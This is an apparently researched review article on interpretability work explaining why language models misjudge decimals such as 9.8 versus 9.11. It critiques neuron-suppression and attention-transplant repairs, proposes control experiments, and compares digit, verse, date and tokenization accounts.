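Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in the same Llama model that promotes the word "John" both when the text is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's description in the Choi database does not mention "John", so a search of the descriptions for that name would miss it.

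Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at the same time, doing so in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This suggests that a "bible" neuron active on a decimal question is probably making one contribution there, but that contribution may not concern the Bible. Finding out would require looking at what the neuron adds to the residual stream on that question.

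Meng and colleagues suggest another possibility, that too many active concepts "distracted" the model. In that case, the neurons interfere with the comparison simply because they are active, regardless of how verses are numbered, and turning down any large group of unneeded neurons should help.

The linter also found a cluster about climbing, which the researchers describe as active but irrelevant. In the American grading system, a 5.11 climb is harder than a 5.8, so a model that read decimals as climbing grades would make the same mistake. This explanation would have seemed as natural as the one about Bible verses if suppressing the climbing neurons had corrected the answer. If suppressing them really makes no difference, that counts against the simplest form of the distraction account, in which any unneeded concept does harm. It would also show that a plausible label is weak evidence that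 a cluster caused the error.

### A preference for the shorter number

The test's most serious weakness is that the number with one decimal digit was the larger in all 1,280 questions. Suppressing the neurons may therefore simply have shifted the model towards the shorter option.

Suppose a model ignores the numbers' values and picks the shorter number 55% of the time before suppression and 76% of the time afterward. It would produce exactly the reported scores, although its ability to compare decimals had not improved. On a mirrored set of questions, where the longer number is always larger, as in 9.3 and 9.47, its accuracy would fall from 45% to 24%. Its average over the two sets would be 50% both before and after suppression.

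Such a shift could happen without any improvement in arithmetic. Some of the suppressed neurons might raise the scores of two-digit endings in general, perhaps because these often follow a chapter number and a punctuation mark in Llama's training text. Switching those neurons off would make "11" less likely and "8" relatively more likely whatever the question was, which would look like better arithmetic on the original questions.

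The mirrored set would be a good test because the suspected mistake still produces correct answers there. A model that treats the digits after the point as whole numbers still ranks 9.47 above 9.3, since 47 is greater than 3. Accuracy on the mirrored questions should stay about the same if suppression makes the model compare decimals properly, but fall if it only makes the model favour shorter numbers.

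Swapping the order of the numbers does not deal with this problem, but it does rule out a different one, in which the model comes to prefer whichever number the question mentions first. That preference would help on half of the questions as much as it hurt on the other half.

Another simple check would be to ask the model which number is smaller. Between 9.8 and 9.11, the correct answer is 9.11, so a general preference for the shorter number would lower the score, while better comparison would raise it.

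### Why random neurons are a weak comparison

Switching off random neurons had almost no effect, but this is less impressive than it seems, because a random neuron is probably doing very little at any given token. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (November 2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, found that a model needs only a small share of its neurons at any one token. The paper's figures all came from one model, so inneratom-ai (November 2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran the test on 23 others, keeping the most active neurons at each token and setting the rest to zero. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep prediction error from rising by more than 2.9% ranged from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest.

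If Llama is similar, roughly 310 to 390 of any 500 random neurons would be unnecessary at a typical token. The others would have many different functions, and any small effects they had on the decimal question would tend to cancel out. Switching off such a group should therefore give a result close to the baseline, whatever caused the error.

Bible-verse neurons are more likely than random ones to respond to short numbers separated by punctuation. The experiment therefore compared neurons that were probably active with neurons that were mostly inactive. It showed that suppressing the Bible-verse neurons has a much larger effect than suppressing a random group, but it did not show that this is because of their connection with the Bible.

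The climbing neurons and neurons that respond to prices or sports scores would be good candidates for a stricter control, matched for layer and activity. If suppressing them across all 1,280 questions also raised accuracy to about 76%, the distraction account would be much more plausible. If accuracy stayed near 55%, the case that the Bible-verse neurons play a specific role would be considerably stronger.

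### Unknown effects on other abilities

Meng and colleagues do not report how suppressing the neurons affected anything besides decimal comparison. Disabling even a few neurons can badly damage a model. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), researchers disabled five neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an earlier model of the same size. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.88 to about 1.5 million, which means it could no longer produce sensible language. Models damaged in this way scored zero on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

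The researchers had searched for those five neurons because they were critical. The 500 Bible-verse neurons aren't critical in that sense, since Llama answered questions more accurately without them. Any damage from switching them off is likely to be narrower, and so easier to overlook.

The obvious places to look for side effects are the subjects named in the neurons' descriptions. Without its Bible-verse neurons, Llama may be worse at quoting scripture or finding a passage from its chapter and verse. Suppressing the date and phone-version neurons as well could make it worse at telling which of two dates or software versions is later.

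## What did other attempts to repair the same decimal error find?

Two later projects also looked inside a model for the cause of bad decimal comparisons. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, August 2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Transluce had used. It reports that changing eight suspect neurons did not help, but changing the attention heads in one layer corrected the answer. *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs* (Singhvi, 2025) studied Gemma-2-2B-IT, a smaller model from Google, and got more correct answers by switching off about 50 neurons in its last layer.

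The two projects attribute the error to different parts of the network. Both need careful reading, because Singhvi's was an informal project of about 15 hours and Sandoval's paper contradicts itself on several important points.

### One question in three formats

Sandoval asked Llama "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" in three formats. The chat format uses the model's official template, the Q&A format puts "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, and the simple format adds "Answer:" at the end. In the main results, the Q&A format always produced the wrong answer and the simple format always produced the right one. Sandoval reports the chat format's error rate as 95% in one passage and 100% in another.

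The appendix reverses one of these results from the main text, reporting a 100% success rate for the prompt with "Q:" and "A:". This is the only evidence that Llama answers correctly after a plain "Q:". Some plain wording probably works where the chat template fails, but it is unclear which. This uncertainty affects all the later experiments, because each compares a working run with a failing one.

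Sandoval ran each of the main tests 1,000 times, but the repeated runs add little evidence. They used a temperature of zero, at which the model always outputs its most likely token, so each test repeated one computation 1,000 times. The reported 95% confidence interval for the repair, 99.7% to 100%, therefore measures only how consistently the same computation gives the same result. It doesn't measure how well the repair works on other questions.

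Some of the percentages are hard to explain. Identical runs should give identical answers, so a 95% error rate is odd. In a comparison of several other models, Sandoval reports error rates such as 85% and 95% from ten runs per model, but ten runs can only produce multiples of 10%.

### The eight suspect neurons

Sandoval tried neurons before attention heads. As candidates, he picked the eight neurons in layers 7 to 15 whose activation at the last token of the prompt was highest in the failing run relative to the working run. Sandoval called them the "Hijacker Circuit", on the theory that the chat format over-activated them and so disrupted the comparison.

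In the first experiment, Sandoval tried to find a setting for the eight neurons that removed the error without making the model incoherent. Sandoval set all eight to the same value, from 0 down to −5 in steps of 0.25, and generated 20 answers at each setting. Sandoval reports no such setting and concludes that interventions on individual components fail.

The second experiment tested steering. Sandoval took the difference between each neuron's activation in the working and failing runs, multiplied it by up to 10, and added it during the failing run. This never corrected the answer.

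According to Sandoval, the model also needs the neurons behind the error to make correct comparisons, so removing the error would remove that ability too. A simpler explanation is that these neurons had little to do with the error, since their activations hardly differed between the failing and working runs. The most active one, in layer 14, was at 1.80 in the failing run and 1.68 in the working run, and most of the others were below 0.2 in both. Setting a neuron to −5 when its activation is normally near 0.1 is also a drastic change, so incoherent output would not be surprising.

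The selection method makes the simpler explanation more likely. It ranked neurons only by their difference in activation, which easily picks out neurons that respond only to formatting. It also measured activation at the end of the prompt, two tokens before the possible answers diverge.

The same problem affects Sandoval's claim that the error becomes irreversible at layer 25. The claim is based on the probability of the token "9", which rises at that layer in the working format but not in the failing one. Since 9.8 and 9.11 both start with that token, the rise shows that the model is about to output a number, but not which one.

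This is at most weak evidence against the Transluce result. Transluce suppressed 500 neurons chosen in a different way, and that repair could work even though an attempt with eight other neurons failed.

### Transplanting attention in layer 10

Sandoval had more success with attention patterns, the weights that determine how much an attention head takes from each earlier token. Sandoval recorded the patterns of all 32 heads in layer 10 during the working run and copied them into the failing run, and the model then answered 9.8. Doing the same in layer 9 or layer 11 failed. Copying a layer's whole output made the model answer with strings of punctuation and code fragments.

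Sandoval also did the reverse transplant, copying patterns from the failing run into the working run, and the model began to answer 9.11. A two-way result is better evidence than a repair alone, because a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce a specific wrong answer in one direction and the right one in the other. If the result is correct, something about the format affects the model's answer to this question through the attention heads in layer 10.

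However, the procedure leaves room for doubt. Sandoval describes copying the patterns in some places and the heads' outputs in others, and the outputs also include the content that the heads pick up. Sandoval also matched prompts of different lengths by position, so a weight for one word in the first prompt may have been applied to a different word in the second.

Sandoval reports that any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads are enough to repair the error, that seven are never enough, and that the odd-numbered heads never help. From this, Sandoval suggests that transformers may generally divide functions between even and odd heads.

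There is no obvious reason why the even-numbered heads would be the suitable ones. A head's number only indicates where its weights are stored, and swapping heads 4 and 5, with all their weights, within Llama's layer would not change what the model computes. If 16 of the 32 heads were suitable and their positions were random, the chance of getting exactly the even-numbered ones would be about one in 600 million. A pattern this regular is more likely to come from the code that performs the transplant than from training.

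The paper also gives incompatible accounts of the result:

- The abstract has any eight even heads as sufficient, but the introduction has all 32 heads as necessary, with no subset achieving even partial success.
- One figure caption gives each even head a 100% success rate when used individually, while a table gives single heads a success rate of 0%.
- Sandoval describes testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads, 50 times each. That would take about 6.5 million runs, or more than 360 per second for the five hours of computing time that the paper reports.

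Sandoval's explanation for the threshold of eight doesn't work either. Sandoval argues that a correct comparison needs five particular SAE features, that each even head activates two or three of them, and that only a set of eight heads is sure to activate all five. But if any eight heads activate all five features, choosing one head for each feature gives a set of five that does too. Adding any two more heads would make a set of seven that works, yet Sandoval reports that no set of seven does.

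### One repair in five pairs

Sandoval tested the transplant on five pairs of numbers.

| Pair | Simple format | Q&A format | Effect of the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Correct | Wrong | Corrected |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Not corrected |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Correct | Correct | Not needed |

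The model made an error on two pairs, and the transplant corrected one of them. Sandoval describes this as success on 80% of the pairs, a figure that seems to include the three that needed no repair. The transplant may have failed on 10.9 and 10.11 because the simple format gave no clear answer for that pair, so there was no working run to copy from.

The shorter number is the larger one in all five pairs, so these tests, like Transluce's 1,280 questions, can't distinguish better comparison from a preference for shorter numbers. They do suggest that the error is narrow, because a model that always treated the digits after the point as whole numbers would also have chosen 3.25 over 3.4 and 8.12 over 8.7. Both pairs that Llama got wrong include a number ending in .11, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

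Even if the transplant works as described, it is more useful for diagnosis than for repair, because it needs a recording of the model answering the same question correctly, and anyone with that recording already has the answer. To use it as a repair, a researcher would have to show that patterns recorded on one pair of numbers correct the model's answers for other pairs.

No independent replication or published criticism of Sandoval's results seems to have appeared. The paper links to its code, but its links to the stored activations and demonstration still contain the placeholder "YOUR-USERNAME". A news item from Sandoval's engineering school, NYU Tandon, titled *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, reports a 60% improvement in accuracy and no effect on overall performance. In the paper, however, 60% is the share of the attention pattern that had to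 be replaced, and Sandoval reports no tests of overall performance.

### Gemma's habit of answering yes

Singhvi used far more questions, with 500 for each of six kinds of comparison. Each question had the form "Is a > b?", and Gemma could answer only "Yes" or "No".

| Kind of comparison | Correct when the answer is yes | Correct when the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals of different length | 100% | 15% |
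| Decimals of equal length | 100% | 5% |
| Integers of different length | 99% | 71% |
| Integers of equal length | 99% | 74% |
| Strings of different length | 13% | 85% |
| Strings of equal length | 27% | 76% |

When asked whether one decimal is greater than another, Gemma nearly always answers yes. It would usually agree both that 9.11 is greater than 9.8 and that 9.8 is greater than 9.11. Transluce described a different mistake in Llama. A model that read the digits after the point as whole numbers would do well on decimals of equal length, such as 3.47 and 3.52, because 52 is greater than 47. Gemma did even worse on those than on decimals of different length.

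So does suppressing neurons make Gemma better at comparing numbers, or does it just stop the model from saying yes? The lead of "Yes" over "No" can be split into two parts:

lead = s + b

Here s depends on which number is larger, and b is a constant bias towards yes. If s is +1 when the right answer is yes and −1 when it is no, and b is 1.5, then yes leads by 2.5 or 0.5, and the model answers yes both times. Removing b leaves +1 and −1, so both answers are correct. If the model had no information about which number was larger, s would be zero, and removing b would leave yes and no tied.

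Removing a bias can therefore produce correct answers only if the model has already made the comparison somewhere. Singhvi found evidence that Gemma does make it. Singhvi converted the residual stream at each layer directly into a choice between "Yes" and "No" to see what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. Accuracy was close to chance for most of the network, reached 80–90% around layer 23, and fell back almost to chance for decimals at layer 25, the last layer.

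Singhvi concludes that the last layer corrupts the model's knowledge, but the same measurements fit a milder explanation. The result of the comparison seems to be still present in the last layer, with the dividing line between yes and no in the wrong place. Accuracy was highest at layer 23, where the bias towards yes was close to zero, and the bias grew again after that. In the last layer's activations, questions with the answer yes still formed a separate group from questions with the answer no.

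*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found a similar gap with numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Simple classifiers trained on the models' hidden states could tell fairly accurately which number was larger, while the models' answers were right only 50–70% of the time. A classifier may pick up information that the model never uses, so its accuracy doesn't prove that the model can draw on the same information to answer. But training the models to represent the comparison more clearly also made most of them answer more accurately, which suggests that the representation and the answers are connected.

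To find the neurons responsible, Singhvi scored each neuron in the last layer by its activation times its gradient, which showed whether it contributed towards the right answer (helpful) or the wrong one (harmful). Suppressing the 50 most harmful of the layer's 9,216 neurons raised accuracy considerably, and suppressing about 10 raised it less. Accuracy rose most on integers of equal length and decimals of different length. The results were similar when Singhvi chose the neurons using one part of the data and tested the effect of suppressing them on another.

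This ranking scores a neuron as harmful if it pushes towards yes more strongly when the answer is no. A neuron that adds the same amount to "Yes" every time scores near zero, because about half of the questions have the answer yes and it helps as often as it harms. A harmful neuron might add 0.4 to the lead when the answer is yes and 0.6 when it is no. Suppressing it lowers the lead by 0.5 on average, which reduces the bias. It also widens the gap between the two kinds of question by 0.2, which is a real improvement in comparing the decimals but a smaller effect in this example.

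To measure the two effects separately, researchers could pair every yes question with every no question and count how often the yes question has the higher lead. Better comparison would raise this count, while removing a constant bias would leave it unchanged. They could also lower the score of "Yes" by a fixed amount without changing any neurons. If that worked as well as suppressing the 50 neurons, the suppression would only be moving a threshold. Asking "Is a < b?" would test how well the repair generalizes, since the held-out questions all used the original wording.

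### Where models make correct comparisons

Other researchers have traced how models compare numbers when they get the answer right. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) published the earliest detailed account, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. They gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. To find which parts of the model were involved, they gave some parts the same sentence with 1701 as the starting year. A part that normally favours numbers above 32 would then favour numbers above 1, making the model's predictions worse.

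Hanna and colleagues found that seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 carry the starting year to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 use it to make later years more likely. This circuit kept 89.5% of the original performance when the rest of the model received the 1701 version of the sentence. No single neuron could do the comparison, because a neuron's output vector is fixed and the right set of years changes with the starting year. But adding together the contributions of the ten most important neurons in the layer-10 MLP gave a rough version of the comparison.

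The circuit also causes errors. When a sentence gave the year a war ended and asked for the year it started, GPT-2 used the same circuit and still predicted a later year. Suppressing the circuit would stop this mistake, but the model could then no longer complete the ordinary sentences. The model uses the circuit in the wrong cases, so a repair would have to act on whatever activates it.

In the student workshop paper *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) tested whether different models compare numbers in the same way. Their questions, such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", had the same form as Singhvi's but used whole numbers. They used six models that answered at least 98% of these questions correctly. They then swapped the two numbers and patched activations from one version of the question into the other.

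In Qwen2.5-3B, patching one head in layer 24 moved the answer 37% of the way from wrong to right, and patching another in the same layer moved it 20%. No other head moved it more than 7%. The other Qwen models also had one or two heads that were the most influential, in layers 17 to 22. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, the yes and no questions were already separate before the layer with the most influential head, so the comparison must have begun earlier. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these two models spread the comparison over many heads.

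Their own scores support this for Gemma, where the top three heads have almost equal scores, but less clearly for Llama. Llama's best head scored 23% and its second 9%, a bigger lead than in Qwen2.5-7B, where the scores were 22% and 13%. The scores also give no support to a general division between even and odd heads. Of the ten most influential heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, five are even-numbered and five are odd-numbered, and none is in layer 10. This doesn't refute Sandoval's result about even heads, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct is an earlier model and was doing an easier task.

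Models of the same size and shape can differ too. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 Small with Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads. On the task with years, the paper reported two specialised heads in GPT-2, but five in Pythia, along with a contribution from late MLPs. Its standard measure of accuracy was unstable for Pythia on this task, so the Pythia result is less certain.

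The components researchers find also depend on their method. Zhang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2, but only one is among Hanna's seven, partly because Zhang's team looked for heads that specialise in comparison, while Hanna's team included any head that contributed. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used a third method, training a second network to break the same model's MLPs into features. Some of these features favoured larger numbers, as Hanna's neurons do. Others applied only to a narrow range of starting years, and one favoured smaller numbers.

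Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, suggests that the difference between the models depends on whether their attention heads share some weights. In Qwen2.5, several heads share the weights that determine what they read, while in Pythia each head has its own. On three other tasks, removing one to six heads broke Qwen2.5's performance, while breaking Pythia's sometimes required removing more than a hundred. But Llama 3 and Gemma 2 share weights in the same way as Qwen, and Bhardia and colleagues found no similar concentration in them. Differences in training probably matter as well, a possibility Venkatesh raises.

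### Can all the locations be right?

| Study | Model | Where an intervention changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 500 neurons with descriptions related to Bible verses |
| Sandoval | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Attention heads in layer 10 |
| Singhvi | Gemma-2-2B-IT | About 50 neurons in the last layer |
| Bhardia and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, with no error | Two attention heads in layer 24 |
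| Hanna and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, with no error | Heads in layers 5 to 9 and MLPs in layers 8 to 11 |

The Gemma result doesn't conflict with either of the Llama results, because it concerns a different mistake in a different model. A push towards answering "yes" cannot explain why Llama picks 9.11 when asked to choose between two numbers. There is no particular reason to expect that suppressing neurons in Llama's last layer would repair its error.

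The two Llama results are also compatible. An error can depend on a chain of steps, and breaking the chain at any point may correct the answer. The attention heads in layer 10 might pass on information about the format that makes later neurons respond to 9.11 as a verse or a date. Both interventions would then work, though neither would target the sole source of the error. The 500 neurons aren't really a single location, since Meng and colleagues chose them from the whole network by their descriptions.

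The evidence for Meng and colleagues' repair is much stronger, though. They showed an improvement over 1,280 questions, while Sandoval corrected only one of the two pairs of numbers that needed it. A researcher could test whether the two repairs act on the same mechanism by repeating the layer-10 transplant and recording the activity of the Bible-verse neurons in later layers. If those neurons became less active as the answer changed, the repairs would probably share a mechanism. If they stayed as active but the answer still changed to 9.8, the transplant would be working some other way.

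## Do verses and dates explain why models misjudge decimals?

Associations with Bible verses and dates would explain why Llama says 9.11 is greater than 9.8, but several other explanations predict the same answer. Suppressing the Bible-verse neurons doesn't settle which is right, because those neurons may do more than their descriptions mention. Distinguishing these explanations requires questions on which they predict different answers.

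### The rival accounts

- The model treats the numbers as labels, such as verses, dates or software versions, and 9.11 comes after 9.8 in all three. The error should then fade when the text makes clear that the numbers are quantities, such as prices.
- The model compares the digits after the point as whole numbers, 11 against 8, with no verse or date involved. The subject of the text should make little difference.
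- The model leans towards one answer, such as "yes" or the second number, whatever the values are. Swapping the two numbers should turn many wrong answers into right ones, and many right ones into wrong ones.
- The format of the prompt changes the computation. The same pair should come out right in one layout and wrong in another.
- Too many active concepts interfere with the comparison. Irrelevant text should make errors more frequent, and suppressing almost any large group of unneeded neurons should make them rarer.

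Several of these explanations could be true at once. Format and interference might explain when a comparison goes wrong, but neither explains why the wrong answers follow a pattern. If interference simply disrupted the comparison, the model would fail on 9.8 and 9.85 about as often as on 9.8 and 9.11. Both explanations therefore have to be combined with one of the first three.

A prompt's layout alone can greatly affect accuracy. In *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users asked GPT-5's chat model to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11. One user found that the model was right about 45% of the time when the prompt was on a single line, and about 10% of the time when the same words were split over three lines.

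The evidence for interference is weaker. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* reports that formatting tokens made up 75.6% of the attention output in Llama's layer 10 when the model failed and 59.4% when it succeeded, which suggests that formatting was crowding out the numbers. However, manually varying the share between 40% and 60% had no effect on the answer.

### Digits, values and tokens

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that models store numbers digit by digit. A model that stored each number as an exact quantity would have no trouble comparing 9.8 and 9.11. The study used only whole numbers and covered Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

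Their first clue was Llama's addition mistakes. Across 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. When the correct total was 833, for example, the model was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. Noise in a stored digit can cause an error of any size, but if the model stored the whole quantity, noise would mostly cause near misses.

Levy and Geva asked Llama which of two numbers was larger when they differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. A model that compared quantities should have made the fewest errors when the hundreds differed, because those numbers are furthest apart.

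To look for the digits inside the model, Levy and Geva trained probes, which are simple functions that try to read a piece of information from a model's activations. They gave each digit t a point on a circle:

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

The ten digits are placed on a circle, 36 degrees apart, so 9 sits next to 0. For each position in a number (units, tens and so on), a probe learned to map the model's activations to a point on this circle, and the point's angle gave the digit. On numbers not used in training, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Probes for digits in most other bases rarely exceeded 20%, and probes that read the whole number from a single circle succeeded less than 1% of the time.

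To test whether Llama uses this digit code, Levy and Geva also gave it prompts like "375 + 0 =" and reversed the part of the activations that encoded one digit. This moves the digit to the opposite side of the circle, a change of 5, so editing the middle digit of 375 should produce 325. Llama gave exactly the intended answer in 10–15% of cases, compared with less than 1% for a similar edit to a straight-line code for the number's value. About half of the answers were close to the intended one. The digit code therefore affects what Llama writes, but because so few answers were exact, Llama may well hold the number in other forms too.

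The model does seem to represent a number's approximate size. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* trained probes to estimate a number's magnitude, and in Mistral 7B the typical error was 2.3% on simple prompts and about 19% on scientific papers. When two numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing their estimated magnitudes was no better than guessing. Since 9.8 is only 7.6% larger than 9.11, an approximate size would be little help in comparing them unless the model's own estimate is much more precise than the probe's.

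*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) found the same mixture in models' outputs. Six models judged how similar pairs of whole numbers were, and their judgments reflected both the numerical distance between the two and how many characters must change to turn one into the other.

Storing digits doesn't by itself produce the decimal error, though. Comparing 9.8 and 9.11 one digit at a time from the left gives the right answer, because the 9s match and 8 is greater than 1. To get it wrong, the model must also align the digits after the point from the right, as in whole numbers, which makes the first digit of 11 a ten and the 8 a unit. They should be aligned from the left, since both are tenths. Levy and Geva didn't test decimals, so their results don't show which alignment a model uses after a decimal point.

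Tokenization may encourage models to misread decimals. Llama 3 has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so the "11" in 9.11 is the same token that means eleven elsewhere. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* treats this as the main cause of the error, but also notes that a token's ID doesn't indicate the size of the number. Llama must have learned from its training text that eleven is more than eight, then misapplied this to decimals. The survey recommends fixed three-digit tokens as a remedy and gives Llama 3 as an example, but Llama 3.1 is the model in which researchers have studied this error most closely.

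Splitting numbers into single digits doesn't reliably prevent the error either. Google's Gemma 3 models split numbers this way, but Gemma-3-27B still chose 3.11 over 3.9 in *Which one is larger?* (2025), a blogger's informal test. The mistake therefore doesn't require a single token for 11, though one trial can't show how often it happens.

Changing a trained model's tokenizer, the obvious experiment, itself harms performance. In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a trained model with altered tokenizers, number formats or position encodings, and every altered version did worse than the original. A drop in accuracy after such a change would therefore be weak evidence about what causes the decimal error.

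### Pairs that separate the accounts

The table gives the number that a model would choose as larger under each account.

| Pair | Larger decimal | As verses | As dates | As versions, or as whole numbers after the point | Always the second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11 | 9.11 | 9.11 | 9.11 |
| 9.8 and 9.85 | 9.85 | No such verse | No such date | 9.85 | 9.85 |
| 9.80 and 9.11 | 9.80 | No such verse | No such date | 9.80 | 9.11 |
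| 31.8 and 31.11 | 31.8 | 31.11 | No such date | 31.11 | 31.11 |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | 8.7 | 8.12 | 8.12 | 8.12 | 8.12 |

If the numbers can't be read in a given way, the model would presumably treat them as decimals. Reading them as versions or as whole numbers always leads to the same choice, so the two readings share a column, and no list of number pairs without context can distinguish them.

The pair 9.8 and 9.85, a useful check on repairs, can't separate these accounts, since all of them lead to the right answer.

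Writing 9.8 as 9.80 before comparing it with 9.11 should help under almost every account of the error. It gives both numbers two decimal places, turns 8 into 80, and rules out reading 9.80 as a verse or date. Padding is therefore a good way to avoid the error, but its success does little to identify the cause. In the forum thread, one user reported that GPT-5's chat model got 5.9 − 5.11 wrong but 5.90 − 5.11 right, and another got the right answer by telling the model to write all numbers to the same number of decimal places. These were subtractions, which slightly favours misaligned digits over verses as the explanation, because people don't subtract Bible verses.

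Comparing 31.8 with 31.11 separates the date explanation from the verse explanation. The number 31.11 can't be a date in either order, because there is no 31st month and November has only 30 days. Genesis does have verses 31:8 and 31:11, so a model that confused decimals with verses should still judge 31.11 to be larger.

Meng and colleagues' test on Llama already contains evidence of this kind. Their 1,280 questions used 20 whole numbers before the point, and at most 12 of these can be months, so at least 40% of the questions can't be dates in the American order. If such dates caused all of Llama's errors, the errors would all be in the other 60%. The overall error rate of 45% is compatible with that, but also with errors spread evenly over all the questions. Separate error rates for each whole number would show which is the case.

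A breakdown by order would be just as valuable. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always chose the second number would have scored 50%, and Llama scored 55%. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always answered with the second number when given one worked example. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) reversed the order in which questions mentioned two entities and found that smaller models, including Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo2-7B, often followed the order instead of their own numerical knowledge. Larger models were more likely to use that knowledge.

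No fixed rule explains all of Llama's answers in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, though that test covered only five pairs. The model compared 8.7 and 8.12 correctly, although every account in the table predicts a mistake. Perhaps a misreading makes a wrong answer more likely without always causing one, and the effect is unusually strong for 9.11 because of September 11. But that wouldn't explain why the model also got 10.9 and 10.11 wrong.

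There is more direct evidence for another model, Qwen2.5-7B. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) reproduces a wrong answer in which the model first compares the 9s and then writes, "Since 11 is greater than 8, .11 is greater than .8." This is the whole-number mistake, with no mention of verses, dates or versions. A model's written reasoning can differ from the computation that produced it, but the model had this sentence in its context when it wrote its final answer, so the false step may well have contributed to that answer.

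### The same numbers as prices or versions

Adding context to the question can show whether a model mistakes 9.8 and 9.11 for labels, such as verses or dates, or compares their endings as whole numbers. If the question introduces them as prices in dollars, a model that had mistaken them for labels should now answer that 9.8 is larger, while one that compares the endings should still answer 9.11. If the question introduces them as software versions, both models should answer 9.11, which is then correct. A model that treats everything as a decimal would wrongly answer 9.8.

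In *9.9 vs 9.11*, Zhu Liang (2025) asked several models which number was bigger, and all of them correctly chose 9.9. When asked "which version is bigger", Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose 9.9 and gave a mathematical explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.11, but its explanation treated the numbers as decimals. Liang thinks developers have fixed the mathematical question in a way that made models worse at the version question.

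This suggests that how a model interprets the numbers matters, and that training can move its default interpretation from one extreme to the other. It doesn't show that Llama's error in 2024 came from reading decimals as version numbers. Liang's list of settings where 9.11 follows 9.9 also wrongly includes the Dewey system. Libraries shelve Dewey numbers as decimals, so 595.11 comes before 595.9.

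Asking whether 3.9 or 3.11 is larger is ambiguous unless the question specifies decimals, which makes errors harder to count. In *Which one is larger?*, GPT-5 with reasoning switched on gave 3.9 as the larger decimal, but its response also noted that Python 3.11 is a later version than Python 3.9 and ended with a question about which comparison was meant. The blogger conceded that the question was badly designed and planned to add "as decimals".

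### What a successful suppression leaves open

Suppressing the Bible-verse neurons improved Llama's answers, but Meng and colleagues noted that those neurons may have no special connection with scripture. They could carry one general signal, learned from verses, section numbers, dates and versions, that marks the second part of a pair as a whole number.

On this view, the verse account and the whole-number account describe the same neurons, and disagree only about how much those neurons convey. Two experiments could help to settle this:

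- Researchers could record the neurons while Llama compares prices. If the neurons stay active and the errors continue, the signal is probably a general one. If both fall together, the verse account gains support.
- They could copy the neurons' activations from a question about real verses into a decimal question. If the neurons represent scripture, the effect should go beyond the order of the numbers. Asked what 9.11 refers to, for instance, the model should become more likely to name a book of the Bible.

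SAE features raise the same problem. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* labels one feature "length confusion" and another "error blocker", names that imply an explanation. The paper acknowledges that it based these labels on when the features were active and did not test what the features cause.

### How often models still make the error

By 2025, large models rarely made mistakes comparing decimals in a clearly mathematical setting. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, asked eight models for the largest or smallest number in lists of two to five. The 500 questions had values from tiny fractions to hundreds of trillions, and in many lists the numbers began with the same digits. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

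| Model | Little or no written reasoning | Extensive written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.4 | – |
| Kimi K2 | 99.6 | – |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT OSS 120B | – | 99.2 |

The two Gemini models, which split numbers into single digits, made no mistakes. GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick, which use longer number tokens, made a few, but the four models differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only weak evidence about tokenization.

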